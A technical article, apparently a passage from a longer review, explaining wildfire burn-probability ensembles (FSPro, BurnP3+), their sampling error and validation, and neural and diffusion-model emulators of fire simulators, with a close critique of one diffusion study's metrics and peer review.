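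A look-up table converts the index into fuel moisture and hours of burning. In Finney and colleagues' example, the driest 3% of days have fine dead fuel at 3.2% moisture and six hours of spread, while days in the lowest burning band have 6% moisture and two hours. For wind, the program draws one speed and direction per day from past afternoons at the same time of year. If a forecast exists for the first few days, the program uses it instead of the simulated weather.

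For each sequence, FSPro finds the quickest route fire could take from the current perimeter to every point on a grid, including spread by embers from burning trees. A typical setup has five moisture bands and 49 winds, or 245 kinds of day, and FSPro computes the fire's behaviour for each in advance. A week has $245^7$ possible sequences, about $5\times10^{16}$, so the program can only sample them. Most ensembles took about six hours or less on computers with 16 or 32 processors.

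FSPro's results include burn probabilities, the range of fire sizes, the chance of fire arriving on each day and the chance of flames of a given length. Finney and colleagues note that FSPro could also save every simulated fire, but that 2,016 separate grids would take considerable storage and effort. Storage is now a weak reason not to save them, because a yes-or-no map of a million cells takes 125 kilobytes, so 2,016 of them fit in about 250 megabytes. Those maps would show how often any set of places burned in the same simulated fire.

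WFDSS's training lesson *Overview of FSPro Outputs* gives the example of a manager who wants to know whether a fire will reach the Los Gatos Guard Station. In a seven-day ensemble of 2,016 simulated fires, the chance is less than 40%. The simulated fires averaged 15,844 acres (6,400 ha), half were smaller than 13,152 acres, and one reached 95,934 acres. A single run would probably not have produced a fire that large.

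Each point on the map's 80% contour has, taken by itself, an 80% chance of burning. People often misread the contour as a perimeter and assume that 80% of the fire will lie inside it, or that the fire has an 80% chance of growing to that size. The bands also do not show progress over time, since a simulated fire may reach a given point on the first day or the last. For that reason, the lesson recommends using the output for strategy rather than tactics.

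### How many runs are enough

Each run either burns a given cell or does not, so the count of burned runs behaves like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. If the simulator's probability for the cell is $p$, the standard error of the estimate, which is its typical distance from $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| Burn probability | 50 runs | 1,000 runs | 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
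| 50% | ±7.1 points | ±1.6 | ±0.7 |
| 5% | ±3.1 | ±0.7 | ±0.3 |
| 1% | ±1.4 | ±0.3 | ±0.1 |

Running the simulator four times as many times halves the sampling error in the estimated burn probability. If a cell's true burn probability is 5%, about one in thirteen 50-run ensembles will contain no run that burns the cell, and the resulting map will show it as safe.

The errors for rare outcomes are large compared with the probabilities themselves, though they look small in the table. Getting the standard error down to a tenth of the probability takes about 1,900 runs when the probability is 5%, 9,900 at 1% and 100,000 at 0.1%. Finney and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated one seven-day ensemble six times at each of three sizes (256, 1,024 and 4,096 runs). Probabilities above 0.1 were fairly repeatable, and those below 0.1 were much less so. They concluded that repeatable numbers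 need many thousands of runs.

In practice, the number of runs has varied widely. In a list of 91 ensembles from real incidents in 2007 to 2009, it ranges from 120, for a thirty-day forecast in Montana, to 5,024. *WFDSS Modeling Tips* (2019), a later guide for analysts from WFM RD&A, the federal unit that supports WFDSS, suggests a few hundred runs for the most likely outcome. For rare events, it gives 1,000 as the usual minimum and 3,000 as a good number, with 5,000 only for analysts who have the time.

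Those numbers of runs are better for finding rare outcomes than for estimating their probabilities. FSPro colours a cell pink when its estimated probability of burning is below 0.2%. With 500 runs or fewer, no cell can be pink, because burning in a single run already gives a cell an estimate of at least 0.2%. With 1,000 runs, the pink cells are those that burned in exactly one run, which is compatible with a true probability from about 0.003% to 0.6%.

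Canada's BurnP3+ needs far more runs because it estimates the chance that each place will burn in a fire season, before anyone knows where fires will start. Each run simulates a season by drawing ignition points, fire durations and daily weather. *Accelerating Wildfire Hazard Mapping Across Canada with an AI Surrogate Modelling Framework* (Abdelwahed, Olutayo and colleagues, 2026) describes a national study that divided the country into 54 regions and simulated 20,000 to 150,000 seasons for each, about 22 million fires in all. If a place has a 0.1% chance of burning in a season, an estimate from 30,000 simulated seasons still has a standard error equal to 18% of that chance.

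### Ensembles against real fires

Finney and colleagues compared their 91 ensembles with the real fires. The average simulated fire was larger than the real one in 68 of the 83 cases for which they list both sizes. Some of this is expected even from well-calibrated ensembles, because a few huge simulated fires pull an average above the typical outcome. But over many fires, their averages should add up to roughly the area that burned. The averages in this study add up to about 1.65 million hectares, compared with 0.76 million for the real fires.

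Finney and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to firefighting, which FSPro does not model and which stops the sides and rear of a fire more easily than the front. They included only fires still burning at the end of the forecast period. This favours large fires, yet the simulated fires were still too large.

They also found that real fires spread further than the simulations predicted. They took the lowest burn probability on each real perimeter and assumed that, with good forecasts, 10% of fires would reach the 10% contour. Real fires reached low-probability zones more often than that. However, a perfect ensemble could fail this test. Suppose a fire is equally likely to run in any of eight directions, without overlap. Each cell it could newly burn has a burn probability of 12.5%, so every real fire reaches the 12.5% zone, although only one in eight should under the test's assumption.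 Some of the apparent underprediction may therefore come from the test, though narrow fingers of real fire did run far into areas with low burn probability.

The Corsican test used a Brier skill score, which compares the squared error of the burn-probability map with that of a map that gives every cell the same probability, set in hindsight to the share of the area that burned. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast only as accurate as the constant map scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

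| Fire | Area burned (ha) | Average simulated area (ha) | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiatra | 494 | 366 | 0.32 |
| Calenzana | 119 | 135 | 0.27 |
| Sant'Andrea di Cotone | 1,234 | 2,653 | 0.19 |
| Olmeta di Tuda | 2,118 | 5,744 | 0.06 |
| Ville di Paraso | 1,311 | 1,600 | 0.02 |
| Nonza | 1,612 | 17,972 | −5.32 |
| Ghisoni | 525 | 26,801 | −9.99 |

Three of the seven ensembles were clearly useful, and two were far worse than the constant map. Ghisoni was an unfair test because the fire had several ignitions and burned slowly over days. The best score, at Chiatra, is less impressive than it looks because two errors probably cancelled in part. The forecast missed strong winds that a nearby station measured, which would make the simulated fire too small, and the simulator left out firefighting, which would make it too large.

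### What more runs cannot fix

Running 500 simulations limits the sampling error to about 6 percentage points at most, with 95% confidence. At Nonza the average simulated fire was eleven times too large, which no number of runs would have changed. Let $q$ be the probability that the simulator and the chosen input distributions imply for a cell, and $p^*$ the true probability. The expected squared error of the estimate is

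$$(q-p^*)^2+\frac{q(1-q)}{n}.$$

More runs reduce only the sampling error. If the simulator implies a burn probability of 30% where the true probability is 10%, a thousand runs will give 30%, plus or minus 1.4 points. The map will change little from one ensemble to the next, but it will still be wrong by about 20 points there.

Every FSPro run uses the same fuel map and spread equations, so an outdated map is wrong in all 5,000 runs. According to WFM RD&A, the runs also assume that wind does not vary across the landscape and that living foliage has a fixed moisture of 100%. WFM RD&A also advises against using the models for fires driven by their own smoke plumes.

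An analyst can vary some of this too. Allaire and colleagues cite a system that multiplies the spread rate in each fuel by a random factor between 0.33 and 3, about the size of the error that researchers attribute to spread equations. This widens the ensemble, which helps if it was too narrow, but it does not correct the ensemble's centre when the equation consistently underestimates the spread rate.

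The input distributions are also choices, often based on judgement. Allaire and colleagues set theirs from expert knowledge and published ranges, and left tuning them against observed fires to later work. Ensembles from Spark, an Australian simulator, show how much the choice can matter. In *A Neural Emulator for Uncertainty Estimation of Fire Propagation*, Bolt, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) varied the weather in each Spark run by nudging wind speed, temperature and humidity up or down by 3% of their average every half hour, and wind direction by 2°. After 14 hours the direction is typically about 11° off, whereas in Corsica it could be 60° off from the start. Bolt and colleagues, who call their work a proof of concept, picked 3% because it made the fires in an ensemble visibly different while keeping their general shape. The width of the resulting maps reflects that decision, not the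 measured error of any weather forecast.

The relationships between inputs matter as much as their individual ranges. FSPro draws wind independently of fuel moisture. Suppose a tenth of days are very dry and a tenth are very windy. If half the windy days are also very dry, 5% of days are both, but independent draws would produce only 1%. An ensemble built this way would then contain too few of the days on which fires spread furthest.

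How long wind errors persist has a similar effect. In Corsica, each run kept the same wind error from start to finish. FSPro draws a new wind every day, and over 14 days independent errors mostly average out, leaving about a quarter of the spread that a constant error would produce. The right choice depends on whether the uncertainty comes from a biased forecast, which errs in the same direction for days, or from ordinary changes in the weather.

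### Networks that output the probability map directly

A network can learn to produce the map without running the ensemble. Bolt and colleagues trained one on 145 Spark ensembles of 50 runs each. It takes a probability map and the average and spread of the weather across the ensemble, and moves the map forward half an hour at a time. If $P$ is the chance that a cell has already burned and $F_i$ is the learned chance that source $i$ ignites it, the new value is

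$$P'=1-(1-P)\prod_i(1-F_i).$$

This guarantees that probabilities never fall as time passes. It also combines the sources as if they were independent.

On 35 held-out ensembles, the area the network gave at least a 10% chance of burning overlapped Spark's by 67% (shared area divided by combined area), and the network took 2.3 seconds. An earlier network that imitates single Spark fires reached 73% by emulating 50 fires, but took 44 seconds. Neither could have matched Spark perfectly, because Spark's 10% contour was itself noisy. In a 50-run ensemble, the estimate for a cell with a true probability of 10% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Bolt and colleagues point out that if a wind change arrives at different times in different runs, the fires may split into distinct groups, which an average and a spread describe badly.

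A 2026 neural network by Abdelwahed and colleagues, at Mila in Montreal and Canada's federal forest service, approximates the results of the fire simulator BurnP3+. It uses maps of fuel, terrain and ignition likelihood, plus regional weather and typical fire sizes, to predict burn probability, average fire intensity and average rate of spread. For one region in Quebec, BurnP3+ took 38.9 hours on 32 processor cores, while the network took under three minutes on four cores, or 41 seconds with a graphics processor.

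In five regions outside its training data, the network ranked places by burn probability much as the simulator did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. When Abdelwahed and colleagues converted the output into the 13 hazard classes that planners use, 48% of cells fell in the right class and 87% were within one class of it. This is accurate enough for a first look at where the hazard is.

The network is less reliable for comparing plans, which is a main reason for wanting its speed. In one test, changing the fuel inside a large set of simulated fire scars to a type that burns weakly cut the average burn probability by 72% in the BurnP3+ simulator and by 88% in the network. That left 28% of the original probability in the simulator but 12% in the network, so a planner who trusted the network would underestimate the remaining risk by more than half.

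The network also predicted burn probability poorly in a separate BurnP3+ study in the Northwest Territories. Its normalized error was 4.6, against 0.35 in the national test, and nearly all of it was overestimation. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the two studies set up their simulations, such as the number of runs and the range of fire sizes. Fifteen minutes of further training on one version of the Northwest Territories fuel map reduced the error on three other versions to about 0.3. All four versions cover the same area, so this shows that the network can adapt to a study, but not that it would work in the next one.

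Both networks gain their speed by giving up the members, and with them the joint distribution.

### Whether generative models add only speed

If an ensemble of simulations already produces whole fires in the right proportions, a generative model seems to add only speed. A generative emulator learns from the simulator's runs, so at best it reproduces the simulator's distribution. Running the simulator samples that distribution directly, with a calculable sampling error and no additional error from a network.

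That is a correct description of emulators. Tests on simulated fires cannot refute it, because they treat the simulator's output as the right answer. Speed isn't even a clear advantage over the other networks. If a user wants only a burn-probability map, a network that outputs it directly is faster than sampling many fires, as in the Spark comparison.

An emulator's speed matters more when the simulator it replaces is slow. For a cell with a 5% chance of burning, an emulator that is wrong by 1 percentage point but can draw 5,000 fires has a total error of about 1.05 points. Fifty runs of a slow simulator give an error of 3.1 points, about three times as large. Beyond about 430 runs, the simulator is more accurate than the emulator. FSPro and the Corsican system already manage hundreds or thousands of runs, and cellular automata are faster still. Speed is a much stronger reason to emulate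 coupled fire and weather models, which few agencies could run even 50 times during a fire.

A fire that has spread unusually fast since dawn is evidence that the fuel is drier than mapped. An analyst could account for this by simulating the morning many times and keeping only the runs that match the observed growth. If one run in 10,000 matches, collecting a thousand matching fires would take about ten million runs. A generative model that takes the early growth as an input could learn to produce matching fires directly. The advantage is still only speed, but no agency could run the simulator enough times to make this forecast.

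Fully refuting the objection would require a generative model that has learned something about real fires that the simulator lacks. This could be tested by comparing the two methods on real fires not used to train or tune either one. Both should start from the same information, and the simulator's inputs should be tuned on the same past fires that trained the network. The simulator ensemble should have enough runs to make its sampling error negligible, and the score should reward correct probabilities for whole fires as well as for single cells. If the generative model still scored better, speed could not be the reason. Weather forecasters can make such comparisons because they have decades of records to train and test on, while the two tests of fire ensembles above used 91 fires and seven fires.

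## Training a diffusion model on a fire simulator that contains chance

A cellular automaton that spreads fire by random draw produces different fires from the same inputs, so it is a good way to test a generative model. A researcher can restart the automaton from one burned map as often as needed and measure the range of outcomes, which nobody can do with a real fire.

Yu and colleagues trained a diffusion model to imitate an automaton that simulates fire spread with an element of chance, and published the work in *Geoscientific Model Development* in January 2026. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce an outcome. To their knowledge, theirs is the first for wildfire spread.

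### The rule that spreads the fire

Alexandridis and colleagues designed the automaton in 2008 and first applied it to a 1990 fire on the Greek island of Spetses. At each time step, a burning cell lights an unburned neighbour with probability

$$p_{\text{burn}}=p_h\;p_{\text{slope}}\;p_{\text{wind}}\;(1+p_{\text{den}})\,(1+p_{\text{veg}}).$$

Here $p_h$ is a base chance of ignition, and $p_{\text{veg}}$ and $p_{\text{den}}$ raise or lower it according to the cover and density of the tree canopy. Xia (2025), in *PyTorchFire*, a later program for the same kind of automaton, writes out the other two factors:

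$$p_{\text{wind}}=\exp\!\big(V\,[c_1+c_2(\cos\theta-1)]\big),\qquad p_{\text{slope}}=\exp(a\,\theta_s).$$

$V$ is the wind speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the wind and the direction in which the fire would spread, and $\theta_s$ is the slope up to the neighbour in degrees. In an example with flat ground and a wind of 5 m/s, the base chance is 0.2, the vegetation terms are 0.4 and 0.3, and the wind coefficients are $c_1=0.06$ and $c_2=0.2$. The neighbour directly downwind then has a 49% chance of catching fire at each step, and the neighbour directly upwind has a 7% chance. With $a=0.07$, a ten-degree climb doubles either chance.

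For each simulation, Yu and colleagues drew new values for these coefficients, with $p_h$ between 0 and 0.35, $a$ between 0 and 0.14, $c_1$ between 0 and 0.12 and $c_2$ between 0 and 0.40. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each range into equal slices and takes one value from every slice. The resulting fires vary widely. Wind direction makes no difference when $c_2$ is zero, but when $c_2$ is 0.40, a downwind neighbour is 55 times as likely to catch fire as an upwind one.

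The simulations take only their canopy and slope maps from real places, the sites of two Californian wildfires: the Chimney fire of 2016 and the Ferguson fire of 2018. Every simulation uses a constant wind of 5 m/s, although the paper lists average winds equivalent to 10.5 m/s for Chimney and 8.3 m/s for Ferguson. The table that lists these averages also gives each fire the other's coordinates, so the two sets of results may be labelled the wrong way round.

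### The training data and the test

Each simulation starts from a random ignition point and runs for 100 hours on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. If the grid covers the area listed for each fire, a cell is between 210 and 250 m wide. Yu and colleagues kept one burned map every 20 hours, which gives six maps and five pairs of consecutive maps per simulation (the paper counts six pairs). The network takes the earlier map in each pair as input and is trained to produce the later one. In their first-round *Reply to referee 2*, they say they chose 20 hours so that successive maps would differ enough, and that other recent studies use similar intervals. They trained separate models for the two landscapes, on 50, 100, 200, 500 and 900 simulations.

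The only information the network receives about the fire is the burned map, which does not separate cells that are still burning from cells that have burned out. The network does not receive the canopy, the slope, the wind coefficients, the base chance of ignition or the time since the fire started. The landscape is the same throughout a training set, so the network can learn something about it from the examples, but a model trained on one landscape can't forecast a fire on another. A large burned area could belong to a young, fast fire or an old, slow one, and the network's forecasts have to cover both. Because the network does not receive the simulations' coefficients, differences between them count as chance, as fuel moisture does for the network of Shaddy and colleagues.

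Yu and colleagues tested the model on 50 new simulated fires. Starting from a burned map in one of these fires, they ran the automaton 50 times to the next map, 20 hours later, and averaged the results cell by cell. This average estimates each cell's burn probability, and the model's forecast has to match it. With 50 runs, the standard error of the estimate is as large as 7 percentage points.

### How the model draws a fire

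Let $x^0$ be a burned map from the training data, with 1 for burned cells and 0 for the rest. Training uses copies of it with more and more random noise mixed in, at 600 levels. At each level $t$, the procedure shrinks the previous map slightly and adds a little normally distributed noise with variance $\beta^t$. The steps combine, so the computer can jump straight to any level:

$$x^t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha^t}\,x^0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha^t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha^t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta^s).$$

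The symbol $\epsilon$ stands for a map of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The coefficient $\bar\alpha^t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first level to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the fire is left. When $\bar\alpha^t=0.25$, each cell's value is half its original value plus 0.87 times its noise draw. A burned cell with a draw of −0.5 then has the value 0.07, and an unburned cell with a draw of +0.5 has the value 0.43. Neither value alone is enough to tell whether the cell burned, so the model must also use the surrounding cells and the map of what was already burning.

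One round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a pair of consecutive burned maps from a simulation.
2. Pick a noise level between 1 and 600 at random, and add that much noise to the later map.
3. Give the network the noisy map, the earlier burned map and the noise level.
4. Have the network predict the noise, cell by cell.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that was added.

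This training also minimises squared error, so the network again learns an average, but the fires it averages over depend on the noise level. At the highest noise levels, the noisy map carries almost no information about the later fire, so the best prediction corresponds to the average of all the fires that could follow, which is the burn-probability map. As the noise decreases, the map comes to resemble one fire, and the best prediction corresponds to that fire. In the two-road example, the prediction would start as a mixture of the northern and southern fires and settle on one of them as the noise was removed.

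To draw a new fire, the computer starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. Yu and colleagues use the DDIM sampler (short for denoising diffusion implicit models), which can skip levels. They use 50 of the 600, evenly spaced. At each of these levels $t$, the sampler takes the network's predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$, works out the clean map that this prediction implies, and mixes a smaller amount of the same noise back in to reach the next level $t'$:

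$$\hat x^0=\frac{x^{t}-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha^{t}}\;\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha^{t}}},\qquad x^{t'}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha^{t'}}\;\hat x^0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha^{t'}}\;\epsilon_\theta.$$

Yu and colleagues turned off the sampler setting that adds fresh noise at each stage, so a given starting map and starting noise always produce the same fire. The variation between fires from the same map comes from changing the starting noise. The output values are continuous, but nearly all are close to 0 or 1, so each draw looks like a single burned map. For the test, Yu and colleagues drew up to 50 fires from each starting map and averaged them.

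The network predicts the noise for the whole map at once, and to do this accurately it must learn which cells tend to burn together. A perfectly trained model with enough stages would therefore draw whole fires from the joint distribution, which a model trained with squared error to predict the outcome directly cannot do. How close a real model comes depends on the amount of data and training and the number of stages.

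### The comparison with the same network trained on squared error

The baseline is the same network, trained with squared error to predict the later burned map directly. The network is a U-Net with attention layers and about 84 million weights. U-Nets, a common design for image tasks, process a map at several resolutions and use shortcut connections to carry fine detail across. The published scores with 900 training simulations were as follows.

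| Score | Chimney, squared error | Chimney, diffusion | Ferguson, squared error | Ferguson, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.0143 | 0.0053 | 0.0292 | 0.0081 |
| Hit rate (higher is better) | 0.738 | 0.875 | 0.722 | 0.818 |
| Structural similarity (higher is better) | 0.847 | 0.897 | 0.821 | 0.860 |
| Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) | 180.0 | 38.5 | 151.8 | 59.5 |

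The mean squared error, averaged over the two fires, was 0.0067 for the diffusion model and 0.0218 for the baseline. The typical error in a cell's burn probability (the root mean square) was therefore about 8 percentage points for the diffusion model and 15 for the baseline. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images using features from a network trained to recognise photographs, averaged 49.0 for the diffusion model and 165.9 for the baseline.

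Yu and colleagues defined the hit rate themselves. Among cells that burned in at least one of the 50 simulator runs, it is the share where the forecast is within 0.2 of the simulator's burn probability. A forecast of 35% for a cell that burned in half the runs counts as a hit. The score includes cells that were already burned at the start, which both models should get right easily. If those made up half of the cells scored on the Chimney landscape and the diffusion model got them all right, its overall hit rate of 87.5% would mean a hit rate of 75% on the rest.

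Even a perfect model would not reach 100%, because two independent averages of 50 runs differ by more than 0.2 about 5% of the time when a cell's true burn probability is 50%.

Yu and colleagues repeated the Chimney comparison with two other networks, a U-Net without attention layers and an autoencoder without the shortcuts. With 500 or 900 simulations, diffusion training gave better results than squared-error training for all three networks. With 200 simulations or fewer, diffusion training of the autoencoder did not converge, and squared-error training of that network worked much better.

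### When fifty simulations were too few

On the Chimney landscape, the U-Net with attention layers also performed poorly with the smallest training set, but only on one score.

| Training simulations | Squared error, baseline | Squared error, diffusion | Structural similarity, baseline | Structural similarity, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0199 | 0.0105 | 0.835 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 0.0191 | 0.0077 | 0.838 | 0.837 |
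| 200 | 0.0160 | 0.0065 | 0.844 | 0.869 |
| 500 | 0.0149 | 0.0056 | 0.845 | 0.892 |
| 900 | 0.0143 | 0.0053 | 0.847 | 0.897 |

With 50 simulations, the diffusion model did far worse than the baseline on structural similarity but better on squared error. The same split appeared on the Ferguson landscape, but the gap in structural similarity was smaller (0.694 for the diffusion model against 0.777 for the baseline), and the split was gone by 100 simulations.

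Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images window by window, and it is very sensitive to speckle in areas that should be blank. In its usual form, for values between 0 and 1, random speckle with a standard deviation of 0.03 halves the score of a blank window but adds only 0.0009 to the squared error. A diffusion model trained on too little data could easily leave faint noise over ground that no fire reached. That would explain the reversal, but Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

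The size of the squared-error advantage at 50 simulations is also uncertain. For one entry, the paper reports a squared error of 0.0105 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is squared error on a logarithmic scale, of 17.82. That ratio corresponds to a squared error of 0.0165. The other nineteen pairs of values agree closely, so one of these two numbers is probably a mistake. The diffusion model has a lower squared error than the baseline with either value.

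### Analysis: why the baseline lost on the mean

The published numbers do not support Yu and colleagues' explanation that the gap comes from the diffusion model's ability to capture the stochastic nature of fire spread. They base this explanation on the fact that the two models differ only in training method. But the test target is an average of simulator runs, which is what squared-error training optimizes a model to predict. In their reply to the second referee, the researchers themselves write that conventional deterministic models typically predict "only the mean of possible scenarios".

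The baseline's burn probabilities were at least 12 percentage points (root mean square) away from the best ones its input allowed, which are the average targets for each burned map. Each model's score is the variation in the target among test cases with the same burned map, plus the squared distance between the forecast and that average. The variation includes the sampling error of the 50-run averages and the effect of everything the burned map leaves out. It is the same for both models because both received the same burned maps. The gap of 0.0151 between the two scores is therefore the difference between their squared distances. The diffusion model's squared distance can't be negative, so the baseline's must be at least 0.0151, which has a square root of about 0.12. This assumes that the test fires resemble the training fires, which holds here because the simulations for both came from the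 same coefficient ranges.

So the baseline failed to learn something it could in principle have learned. Eighteen times as much data barely helped, even though each training input comes with a single outcome and estimating an average from single outcomes takes many examples. On the Ferguson landscape, going from 50 to 900 simulations reduced the baseline's squared error from 0.0323 to 0.0292, and the gap between the two models stayed at 0.0211.

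The baseline's errors also suggest that it was poorly fitted. Its maps marked too much fire when Yu and colleagues cut them at a low threshold and missed fire at a high one, which happens when too many values sit in the middle of the range. A network that had memorised its training fires would more likely draw sharp, overconfident maps. All the models used the same learning rate, the best of three candidates, and 200 passes through the data, and those settings may suit diffusion training better. Averaging may also have helped the diffusion model, since errors that differ from draw to draw partly cancel over 50 draws, while the baseline produces one map. Tuning the baseline separately, or averaging several copies of it, would show how much of the gap remains.

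The result is still useful for mapping burn probability on one landscape. With a few hundred simulations to train on, diffusion training produced a much better map than this squared-error network did. But the better map does not show that the diffusion model reproduces which cells burn together.

### Analysis: which scores could show that whole fires are right

Squared error, signal-to-noise ratio, structural similarity and hit rate all compare the averaged forecast with the averaged simulator runs, so they test only burn probability. A model could get every cell's probability right but draw each cell independently, producing scattered dots instead of fires. It would still have the same expected squared error and hit rate as a perfect model.

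The Fréchet inception distance could in principle detect scattered dots if it compared single drawn fires with single simulated ones. Yu and colleagues evidently computed it on averages, since they report that it improves as the number of averaged draws rises from 1 to 50. They also acknowledge that it measures photographic realism, not physical realism. The usual version compares 2,048 features per image, and 50 test fires with five maps each give only 250 images, which is too few to estimate how that many features vary together.

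The paper also reports a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and simulated distributions, but only for the diffusion model. With 900 simulations, it is 169.8 on the Chimney landscape and 252.0 on the Ferguson one, where it was lower (235.0) with 500 simulations. Yu and colleagues take these values, with the Fréchet distances, as evidence that the model's distribution is reliable. But the paper gives no formula for the score and no value for any other model, so a reader has nothing to judge 169.8 against. If the score is a sum over the 4,096 cells, 169.8 comes to about 0.04 per cell, roughly the penalty for forecasting 36% where the truth is 50%. It would then be another cell-by-cell score, which could also have been computed for the baseline's map.

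Yu and colleagues could have gathered better evidence. For every test map, they had 50 whole fires from the automaton and could draw 50 from the diffusion model. Before averaging, they could have compared how much the burned area varied in each set, or counted how often pairs of distant cells burned in the same fire. Matching areas would not prove that the whole joint distribution was right, but a model that produced scattered dots would fail the comparison because its burned area would hardly vary.

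A second set of 50 simulator runs from each test map would also have helped, because its squared error against the first set would show how a perfect emulator scores on this test. Nobody can work out that score from the published figures.

All of these scores also cover only a single 20-hour step. A forecast for several days would use each sampled fire as the input for the next step, so errors could build up.

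### The referees' objections

The referees raised several of these problems in their reviews. In August 2025, one of them, Shunji Kotsuki, recommended rejecting the first version. In comments published with the preprint of Yu and colleagues, he called it a straightforward application of a known method and asked for comparisons with other models common in earth science, including ConvLSTM, a network for sequences of maps, and variational autoencoders, an older kind of generative model.

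The researchers replied that the comparison with ConvLSTM made no sense, because ConvLSTM is a network design and diffusion is a way of training and sampling that works with many designs. They then trained three networks, each with diffusion and with squared error, and described the experiment in a *Reply to referee 1*. Their point about network designs is correct, but it doesn't answer the request for a variational autoencoder, which is a rival way of generating fires. Kotsuki wrote in the second round that a comparison with the deterministic version alone was not enough to justify using diffusion. In the second-round *Reply to referee 1*, the researchers wrote that their earlier work had found variational autoencoders poor at forecasting from a given starting state, and they added no new baseline. The published study therefore shows that diffusion beat one squared-error baseline, but whether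 it beats other generative models on this task is an open question.

Kotsuki also doubted the value of imitating a simulator that is itself only a crude model of fire. He pointed out that weather forecasters train and test probabilistic models on events that happen only once, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a forecast distribution with a single outcome, and he asked whether real fires could be used in the same way. The researchers answered that the simulator gives them "the entire stochastic distribution of fire-spread outcomes", so they can check the model against the true distribution rather than a single perimeter. They left real fires to future work. This is a good reason to begin with a simulator, but they averaged the distribution before comparing the model with it.

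As evidence of realism, the researchers cited earlier studies in which automata of this type reproduced fires in Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain. Those studies support the general approach but do not validate simulations with random coefficients and a constant wind about half as strong as the one listed for the Chimney fire. The researchers say that they aimed for a proof of concept and that the automaton's output is the right answer by definition.

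An anonymous referee asked for a standard check of the probabilities, such as the Brier score or a reliability diagram, which plots forecast probabilities against how often the events happen. The reply was that the Brier score needs yes-or-no outcomes, while the target here is a continuous map, and that the hit rate takes its place. But the 50 simulator runs behind each target are yes-or-no outcomes. If $f$ is the forecast for a cell, $y_i$ is 1 or 0 in run $i$, and $\bar y$ is the average over the runs, then

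$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}(f-y_i)^2=(f-\bar y)^2+\bar y(1-\bar y).$$

The left side is the Brier score, and the first term on the right is the squared error already in the paper. The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the Brier score would have ranked the models the same way as the squared error and added no information. A reliability diagram would have shown whether cells with a forecast of 30% burned in about 30% of the simulator runs.

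The editor asked for major revisions in November 2025 and accepted the paper on 25 December, after both referees had seen it again.

### How much time the model saves

The anonymous referee asked why anyone would use the model instead of running the automaton many times. The researchers answered that the model's main advantage is speed, and that they do not claim it contains any physical information beyond what is in the automaton. They timed both on a machine with an NVIDIA RTX 6000 graphics processor and 96 processor cores.

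| Method | Seconds per fire |
|---|---|
| Automaton | 3.56 |
| Diffusion model, one fire at a time | 0.26 |
| Diffusion model, 10 at a time | 0.086 |
| Diffusion model, 100 at a time | 0.099 |

The diffusion model was between 14 and 41 times faster per fire than the automaton. The reply also has a figure of up to 50 times as many fires per second, but the rates in its table are 11.57 and 0.28, a ratio of 41. An ensemble of 50 fires takes about 5 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for the automaton. The squared-error network would be faster than either, because it makes a burn-probability map in one pass, while the diffusion ensemble needs 2,500.

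The reply omits how many hours of fire each timed run of the automaton covers. If each run covers all 100 hours, the diffusion model needs five steps to match it, and the speed-up falls to between 3 and 8 times.

The automaton in this test also seems slow. Xia reports that the same kind of automaton takes about 0.52 seconds to run 300 steps on a graphics processor. At that rate, 50 steps would take about 0.09 seconds, the same as the diffusion model's best time. The grids and machines may differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a faster version of the automaton could remove most of the diffusion model's speed advantage.

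The training simulations also take time. If 3.56 seconds covers a full 100-hour training run, 900 runs take 53 minutes. The diffusion model then saves about 3.1 seconds per 100-hour fire, so an analyst would have to generate about 1,020 such fires to save as much time as the simulations took, not counting the time to train the network. A fire on a new landscape would need a new set of simulations.

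Yu and colleagues argue that their speed-up is a lower bound, because coupled fire and weather models such as WRF-SFIRE and FIRETEC take hours or days per run. Replacing one of these would save far more time per fire. The team also warns that training a generative model takes tens of thousands of runs, which would be hard to produce with such simulators. Their results suggest that fewer might be enough, since their model trained on 900 simulations and already beat the baseline on most scores when trained on 100. At five hours a run, 900 runs would take 4,500 machine-hours, or about two days on 100 machines. That is too slow for a fire that is already burning, but an agency could do it before the season for a landscape it expects to burn.

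## Training a flow model on physics-based fire simulations

Emulating a cellular automaton saves little time because the automaton already runs quickly. Shaddy and colleagues emulated WRF-SFIRE, which simulates fire and weather together and takes far longer per run. Their network generates maps of fire arrival time for a 3.2 km square, three hours at a time. They trained it with flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity field that carries random noise to an outcome.

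### The simulated fires

The researchers simulated 140 wildfires that burned in the contiguous United States in 2023 and kept 12 more for testing. Each simulation covers 48 hours and starts where and when satellites first detected the real fire. The researchers left out fires that were too small to be representative or that outgrew the 30 km domain, so the network was not trained on the largest fires, which matter most for evacuation planning.

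A simulation gives one map of arrival times, and the researchers cut many training examples from it.

1. Rotate the map by a random angle, together with the terrain, fuel and weather.
2. Pick a random starting hour.
3. Mark every cell that the fire has reached by then as burned. This burned map is one of the network's inputs.
4. Keep the arrival times for the next three hours as the output. Cells that have already burned get the starting time, and cells that the fire does not reach get the end of the period.
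5. Cut out a random square of 128 by 128 cells that contains enough of the fire.

Ten rotations and ten starting hours per simulation give 14,000 examples for training and 1,200 for testing. Rotation teaches the network that a fire driven by a west wind behaves like one driven by a north wind. But all hundred examples from one simulation come from the same fire and the same two days of weather, so the training set is much less varied than 14,000 separate fires would be.

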